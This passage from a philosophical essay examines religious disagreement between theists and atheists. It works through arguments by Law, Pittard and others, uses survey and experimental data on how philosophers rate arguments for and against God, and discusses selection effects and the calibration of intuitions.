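Law thinks Ada can explain why Peter's belief seems reasonable to him even if it is not. People have often appealed to hidden beings to explain what they did not understand. They took the planets for gods, blamed diseases on witches and demons, and thought spirits made plants grow again in spring. Intelligence does little to prevent such mistakes. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, believed in fairies after two girls fooled him with paper cut-outs and a camera.

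Law calls claims about such beings, and about the special powers that go with them, *X-claims*. Many rest on a mixture of other people's stories and a strong personal impression that someone is there. People so often accept false X-claims on this basis that Law thinks it unwise to accept any X-claim on this basis alone. He doesn't say that X-claims are never true or that nobody could reasonably believe one.

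Peter has more trouble explaining Ada's supposed mistake. Ada knows the case for Christianity well and would quite like to be reunited with people she has lost, so he cannot easily blame ignorance or a wish that Christianity be false. He could insist that deep down she is resisting God, but Law calls this a "just so" story because there is little independent evidence for it. Law does grant Peter one good explanation, which is that intelligent people often make honest mistakes about what is reasonable.

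Law's argument seriously challenges Peter's claim that his experiences would be enough by themselves. It doesn't assume that atheism is true, because religions contradict one another so often that theists must also regard many reports of hidden beings as mistaken. However, Peter can object to grouping belief in God with belief in fairies. If God exists, billions of people have been right about the most important hidden being, even if they were wrong about the details. How reliable people are about God's existence therefore depends partly on whether God exists. Law's argument is also weaker against someone whose experiences add to an already fairly strong public case.

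### Pittard: insight that makes a difference

Pittard tries to say when insight gives a person a better reason to favor their own view than that it is theirs. Benton (2020), reviewing Pittard's book *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*, describes its example of two equally good mathematics students, Sierra and Arjun, who disagree about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers the chance to switch. Arjun argues that switching makes no difference. Sierra argues that switching wins two times out of three, because it wins whenever the first pick is wrong, which happens two times out of three.

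Sierra is right. Pittard thinks that if she really sees why her reasoning works, she may stay more confident than would otherwise be reasonable given Arjun's disagreement, even if she cannot find his mistake. The diner who got $43 differs because she remembers her answer but no longer has the steps in mind. Pittard therefore rejects the independence requirement, under which Sierra could not rely on the disputed reasoning.

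He thinks emotional experience can help people gain religious insight. Someone who has never loved anyone might follow an argument about the value of love without appreciating it, and something similar might be true of moral or religious values. This kind of insight would not require skill in philosophical argument.

Bogardus and Burton (2023), in *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight*, set out Pittard's example of how much difference insight could make. Mary lives in a world with five possible religions, only one of which can be true. She has moderately clear insight in favour of hers, but does not yet know whether other people agree with her or are evenly divided among the five. Her credences are:

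| Possibility | Mary's religion is true | Another religion is true |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees with Mary | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| People disagree, and one group has insight | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| People disagree, and no group has insight | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Her total credence in her own religion is 0.81. She then learns that people disagree, which rules out the first row. The other two rows add up to 0.3, including 0.18 for her religion, so her new credence is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. If she had to treat all five religions equally, her credence would be only 0.2.

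The difference comes entirely from the second row, where Mary thinks that if one group has insight, it is probably hers. The result also depends on how likely she thinks it is that anyone has insight. If she had given the second row a total of 0.05 and the third 0.25, with the same proportions within each row, her final credence would have been 0.3. Even a credence of 0.6 may be too low for belief.

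Bogardus and Burton agree that people may keep their view when they can plainly see that another answer is wrong, as when a friend says that each share of the bill is more than the whole bill. But Mary's insight is not that clear, and she knows she might be mistaken about having it. Pittard accepts that people with equally good eyesight should give each other's reports equal weight. Bogardus and Burton think he should treat moderate insight the same way, since it is also fallible. Pittard can reply that Mary still has her reasons in mind and can re-examine them. This reply works better for Sierra, who can test her reasoning by playing the game with three cards.

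Benton asks what happens if Arjun also seems to have insight. If seeming to have it justifies him too, both students may stand firm, and Pittard's view no longer requires much compromise. If it does not, only Sierra is justified, even though their situations seem the same to each of them. Pittard says that a muddled thinker has no genuine insight, however convinced they are, which suggests the second answer.

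He also allows that genuine insight can support a false belief if what the person sees is true but misleading. A theist might have insight into the value of a life with God and an atheist into how terrible the fawn's suffering is, so both could have real support for their beliefs. But to keep their belief when an equally capable person disagrees, each would need reason to think their own view is better supported overall. If they have the same evidence, at most one of them can be right about that.

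### Is an absence of experience an opposite experience?

The colleague who sees an empty quad has good evidence that the dean is not there, because the dean would be easy to see. But if Ada has simply never felt God's presence, she may be more like someone who cannot hear the faint music a friend hears. We would usually suspect that the friend has better hearing, unless we had reason to think the friend often imagines music.

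The rule that Wykstra used about dogs and fleas applies here. An absence of experience counts strongly against God only if Ada would probably have had an experience if God existed. Suppose that 10% of people who seek God would seem to experience him even if he did not exist:

| Share who would have an experience if God exists | Having one | Not having one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 times likelier if God exists | About 1.3 times likelier if not |
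| 90% | 9 times likelier if God exists | 9 times likelier if not |

In the first case, Peter's experience is much stronger evidence than Ada's lack of one, and if they trust each other's reports, both should move towards theism. In the second, his experience and her lack of one cancel out. The argument from hiddenness relies on something like the second case. Those who think God has reasons to stay hidden from many people will think the first is more accurate.

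Ada's lack of religious experience would also count for more if she had prayed in great distress and felt nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions atheists who cite silence and a lack of divine comfort when they were suffering acutely. A loving parent would be most likely to respond at such times. But a believer can still say that God was present without being felt, an explanation nobody would give for not seeing the dean in an empty quad.

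Believers in other religions often come closer to reporting an opposing experience. Some Buddhists report experiences that seem to show there is no self, and a Muslim's experiences may support beliefs that Peter rejects. But Peter and the Muslim agree that God exists. Their disagreement gives each of them reason to doubt the details of what they learn from such experiences, but an atheist needs a further reason, such as Law's, to doubt that either has experienced God at all.

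## How philosophers rate the arguments: surveys and experiments

Much of the dispute between theists and atheists depends on how plausible a premise seems to someone who has thought about it carefully. Surveys and experiments with philosophers can show how strongly these impressions correlate with existing beliefs about God.

### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. In 2020, 1,770 people answered the question about God. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% theism. The rest gave other answers, including agnosticism.

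Most philosophers of religion are theists, unlike most other philosophers. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an online essay by a philosophical theist, puts the share of theists among philosophers of religion at 69.5% in 2020. In 2009 it was 72%, compared with 12% among other philosophers.

People online often cite the 67% figure as the experts' verdict. The essay replies that the relevant experts are philosophers of religion, because they know the arguments for and against God in the most detail. A leading philosopher of language may have given those arguments little thought. If the specialists mostly accept theism, perhaps the arguments for it look better on closer study.

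### Do theists choose the field?

The obvious alternative explanation is that theists are more likely to become philosophers of religion in the first place. Someone who believes in God has reason to think the subject is central to philosophy, while an atheist may think it no more important than the philosophy of sport.

Helen De Cruz favours this explanation. In *Religious disagreement* (2017), she surveyed 518 academic philosophers, including graduate students. Theists made up 60.5% of the philosophers of religion and 15% of the others. Her percentages imply that about 55% of the theists in the sample specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with about 10% of the atheists. A fivefold difference in interest could therefore produce the whole gap even if nobody had changed their mind. Only 17.6% of the philosophers reported a substantial change in their religious outlook since graduate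 school.

A smaller survey supports the same explanation. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had entered the field. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and a third mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions themselves. Only 7%, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their views.

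### Does study change people's minds?

The expertise reading would be more convincing if people tended to become theists by studying the arguments. In De Cruz's smaller survey, 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been religious believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. De Cruz notes that the difference is statistically significant, and it may seem to show that studying the arguments favours atheism.

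But these figures do not take account of how many people started on each side. If everyone else had always been on their present side, the numbers were:

| | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started as a believer | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Started as a non-believer | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

About 14% of those who started as believers lost their belief, while 34% of those who started as non-believers became theists. Because far fewer started as non-believers, the number of believers hardly changed, going from 86 to 85.

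This does not show that study has no effect, because the survey reached only people still in the field. It would miss a student who read Hume, stopped believing in God and became a specialist in ethics, but would include someone who became a theist while working on another subject and moved into philosophy of religion as a result. Both kinds of case make study look more favourable to theism than it is.

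Many of the changes people described were also milder than switching sides. About 16% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and a similar number had become less dogmatic without giving up their views.

Professional philosophers as a group seem to change their views on theism little. Among those who answered the PhilPapers Survey twice, eleven years apart, the share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7% and the share of atheists from 78.6% to 77.2%. Some may have switched in each direction, but if doing more philosophy moves people towards one side, the effect on these totals was very small.

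### Do theists leave philosophy?

The online essay grants that theists may choose philosophy of religion, but suggests that philosophy as a whole selects against them. Religious undergraduates who find philosophy hostile to religion will be less inclined to continue. The profession then becomes more secular, and its courses give the next students the same impression.

This is plausible, but the essay gives no figures on students who left. A study De Cruz cites provides some indirect evidence. It found that 37% of academics at elite American universities were theists, a much higher share than among philosophers. But we would expect the same difference if philosophy gave people good reasons to be atheists. Social pressure may also change the minds of people who stay. One philosopher in De Cruz's larger survey had become more sceptical about religion "not for any good reason", but mainly "because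 of who my peers are".

The essay adds that most of the great philosophers from Plato to Leibniz believed in some kind of God. But their societies influenced them too, and for much of that time it was dangerous to deny God's existence in public.

Selection effects weaken both majorities as evidence about God. If most philosophers of religion were theists before they studied the arguments, their agreement doesn't come from hundreds of separate investigations that all ended in theism. The atheist majority in philosophy is also weaker evidence to the extent that religious students avoid the field. Neither the atheist majority (67%) nor the theist majority (69.5%) therefore settles whether God exists.

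### Rating arguments by name

In a study published in 2016, De Cruz and Johan De Smedt asked philosophers to rate eight arguments for theism and eight against it. Their sample of 802 included 271 philosophers of religion. Of these, 73% were theists, compared with 24% of the others. Philosophers tended to rate the arguments for their own side more highly.

Tobia, in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, raises a problem with ratings of this kind, including those De Cruz reported in 2013. Participants saw only a label, such as "the argument from beauty" or "the argument from evil", and rated it on a scale from "very weak" to "very strong". A theist who sees the label "cosmological argument" may remember the best version of it, while an atheist remembers a worse one. They could then give different ratings without disagreeing about any particular argument.

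Philosophers also disagree about which argument for God is the strongest. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 21% chose the cosmological argument, 18% the design argument and 9% the ontological argument, while about a quarter gave an answer that was not on the survey's list. An atheist can choose one argument as the strongest and still think that all of them are bad.

### Why different ratings need not be biased

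Even if everyone had the same argument in mind, theists and atheists should often rate it differently. Suppose an argument for God is valid and has two premises, and an atheist has a credence of 0.1 in its conclusion. By the rule for adding doubts, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 0.9, so her credence in at least one premise must be 0.55 or lower. A theist with a credence of 0.9 in God could consistently give each premise 0.95.

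If "strong" means that the premises are probably true, the theist should rate this argument much higher than the atheist does. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to doubt a premise, as a theist does when using the Moore shift against Rowe. So a link between people's beliefs and their ratings of strength doesn't by itself show bias.

But "strong" can also mean that an argument gives people a good reason to change their minds. Ruth and Sam agreed that fine-tuning makes theism ten times more probable relative to atheism, but only Ruth ended up believing in God. So an atheist can call an argument for theism strong in this sense. It would be more worrying if people's beliefs about God determined their ratings of strength in this sense, though even then theists and atheists might have different background knowledge that bears on the evidence.

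An argument is valid, by contrast, if its conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether God exists or how plausible anyone finds those premises. If theists are more likely to recognise a valid argument when it supports theism, or atheists when it supports atheism, their beliefs are interfering with their reasoning.

### Tobia's mirror-image arguments

Kevin Tobia tested judgements of both kinds in an experiment with readers of Prosblogion, a blog about the philosophy of religion. The 64 participants all had a background in philosophy or theology. About 68% were theists, 16% were agnostics and 16% were atheists.

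Every participant read the modal ontological argument and its reverse, in random order. The two arguments began with the same rule of logic and definition of maximal greatness, and differed only in their possibility premises and conclusions. Showing both arguments in full removed the problem with labels.

Tobia asked whether each argument was valid, and explained that this meant whether the conclusion followed logically from the assumption, definition and premise. He also asked how strong each argument was on a scale from 1 to 10, but deliberately left "strong" undefined. To compare the two ratings, he subtracted each person's rating of the argument against God from their rating of the argument for God. The averages were:

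| Group | Rating for God minus rating against God |
|---|---|
| Theists | +2.43 |
| Agnostics | +0.43 |
| Atheists | −1.20 |

Theists and atheists each tended to prefer the argument for their own view. Theists, agnostics and atheists differed significantly in how strong they found the argument for God, but not in how strong they found the one against. Belief was still linked to the difference in ratings after Tobia controlled for education and areas of specialisation.

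We would expect coherent people to differ in this direction. A theist who accepts the definition and the logic, and has a credence of 0.9 that God exists, should give 0.9 to the first possibility premise and 0.1 to the second.

The differences were surprisingly small. If that theist used the ten-point scale to rate how probable each possibility premise was, the two ratings would be about seven points apart. The average gap among theists was less than two and a half points. Participants may have meant something other than probability by "strong", or some may have found both premises fairly plausible without noticing that they conflict.

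### Did belief affect judgements of validity?

The results for validity are more troubling. Among theists, 88% called the argument for God valid, but only 65% said the same about the argument against God, a statistically significant difference. Both arguments are valid in S5, and no opinion about the premises would justify judging their validity differently.

Tobia thinks different priors might explain why theists found one argument stronger, but finds it mysterious how they could explain the judgements of validity. He also doubts that participants read "possible" in different senses, because theists would have had to use one sense for the argument they liked and another for the argument they didn't.

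But the second argument is also harder to follow, so some people may have failed to see that it is valid, whatever they believed about God. The first argument uses its opening rule directly: a necessary being is possible, so it is necessary. In the second, the reader has to work backwards, from the absence of a maximally great being in one world to its absence in every world.

If so, atheists and agnostics should also have called the second argument valid less often. Tobia found no significant difference between their judgements of the two arguments, but each group had only about ten people, so the difference of ten percentage points within each group was about one person. The groups were far too small to show that non-theists judged validity more evenly than theists did. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that belief can affect people's logic, but it would take a larger one to show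 that theists and atheists tend to make opposite mistakes.

The agnostics do not provide a neutral standard either, even though they rated the two arguments almost equally. Tobia points out that they may have judged the arguments impartially, or may have given them similar ratings because they were already committed to a middle position.

### When a coherent judgement provides no support

Even if the theists in the experiment were coherent and made no logical mistakes, the argument would give no further support to those who find God's possibility plausible only because they already believe in God, just as "either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5" gives them none.

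Tobia describes the choice in Craig's terms. Using reason *magisterially* means judging religious belief by it, while using it *ministerially* means helping believers understand and defend what they already accept. If natural theologians use reason ministerially, it's no surprise that their beliefs influence how they assess arguments, but they should not present the results as independent evidence for God.

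Tobia compares this with a case in ethics, where someone accepts consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results, because of one impressive argument for it. He thinks that argument's success should not affect how the person assesses a second one. This is right if the person is asking how much support the second argument adds. But if the first argument makes consequentialism more probable, it may also make the second argument's premises more probable. The person can then reasonably be more confident in those premises, as long as they don't count the added confidence as new evidence for consequentialism.

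An atheist has to avoid the same kind of double counting. Someone who finds naturalism attractive for other reasons may therefore become more confident that the fawn's suffering was pointless. That confidence may be reasonable, but only the part that does not come from naturalism can count as a further reason for atheism.

### How philosophers view their opponents

De Cruz's survey of 518 philosophers also asked how they regard people who disagree with them about religion. The typical philosopher of religion considered an opponent a peer in 70–80% of cases, and the typical philosopher in another field did so in 40–60%.

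Asked for the most important factor in being a peer, 60% of participants chose virtues such as being thoughtful and attentive, 17% chose having the same evidence, and 12% chose being equally likely to be wrong. Many of the peers they had in mind may therefore have had different evidence, unlike Feldman's students, who have shared all their reasons. This makes it easier to see how both sides could be reasonable.

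When De Cruz asked about disagreement with a peer in general, 54% of respondents said one must give weight to the peer's opinion, which is the central idea of conciliationism. Another 24% said one need not, and the rest gave other answers. Most respondents gave the same answer about religious disagreements, but 44 said one must give weight to a peer's opinion in general but not about religion. Only seven said the reverse.

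Giving some weight to an opinion requires much less than giving it equal weight. An atheist who lowers her credence in atheism from 0.95 to 0.85 because of a theist's opinion has given that opinion some weight and can still be an atheist. The survey therefore does not show that most philosophers accept Feldman's advice to suspend judgement.

Philosophers were less generous about opponents they did not consider peers. In those disagreements, 71% said they were usually better placed to judge, and only 2% said the other person usually was. It is unlikely that so many were right, because the question was about disagreements with other philosophers, and at most one person in a disagreement can be better placed.

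Atheists were more likely than theists to say that they were usually better placed. This counts against Pittard's prediction, which De Cruz discusses, that theists would be especially inclined to favour themselves because religions often have their own accounts of who is a good judge. But among philosophers of religion, theists and atheists did not differ significantly. De Cruz suggests that this may be because atheists outside the field mostly argue about whether God exists, while theists also argue with one another about difficult points of doctrine, on which it is easier to be modest.

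Atheists whose religious outlook had changed since graduate school were more likely than other atheists to count their opponents as peers. People may find it harder to regard a view as foolish once they have held it, although the survey cannot show that the change in outlook caused the difference.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. About 70% of those who answered said yes (permissivism) and 19% said no (the uniqueness thesis). But the question did not distinguish small differences in credence from ones as large as the difference between theism and atheism.

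### How far to trust a sense that a premise is plausible

Theists and atheists may share more of the intuitions behind the arguments than their ratings suggest. De Cruz and De Smedt describe experiments in which adults who had to answer quickly were more likely to accept false claims about purpose in nature, such as that the sun gives off heat in order to nurture life. Even physical scientists at research universities showed this tendency. An atheist may therefore find the design argument somewhat intuitive but have learned to resist that intuition. The experiments give everyone some reason to be cautious about immediate impressions of purpose, though they don't show that all such impressions are wrong.

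How objective a statement seems can also depend on how strongly one already agrees with it. In another study that De Cruz and De Smedt discuss, students judged moral statements to be nearly as objective as scientific facts, and they thought the statements they agreed with most strongly were the most objective.

Few people can tell by introspection how much their beliefs have affected their impression of an argument. One respondent to De Cruz's survey of philosophers of religion said that, as an atheist, she felt able to approach the arguments objectively. But in Tobia's experiment, both atheists and theists on average preferred the argument for their own side.

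How much this matters depends on how often a premise would seem plausible to someone even if it were false. Suppose theists would find a certain kind of premise plausible 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. A theist who starts with a credence of 0.5 in such a premise and then finds it plausible should raise that credence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. If theists would find false premises of that kind plausible only 30% of the time, the credence should rise to 0.75.

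Nobody knows the real percentages, and they probably vary by person and premise. But the calculation also shows why it can be significant when people find a premise that supports the other side plausible. If atheists would accept a premise that favours theism 30% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, an atheist is three times as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. Rowe's admission that sceptical theists had a serious objection is impressive partly for this reason, since he had no wish to help theism.

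People can also try a version of Tobia's experiment on themselves. A theist who finds it obvious that God is possible can ask whether it seems just as obvious that there might have been no God. An atheist who trusts the impression that some suffering is pointless can ask whether they would trust an equally strong impression that the universe must have a cause. Anyone who treats the two impressions differently needs a reason that does not depend on which conclusion they prefer.
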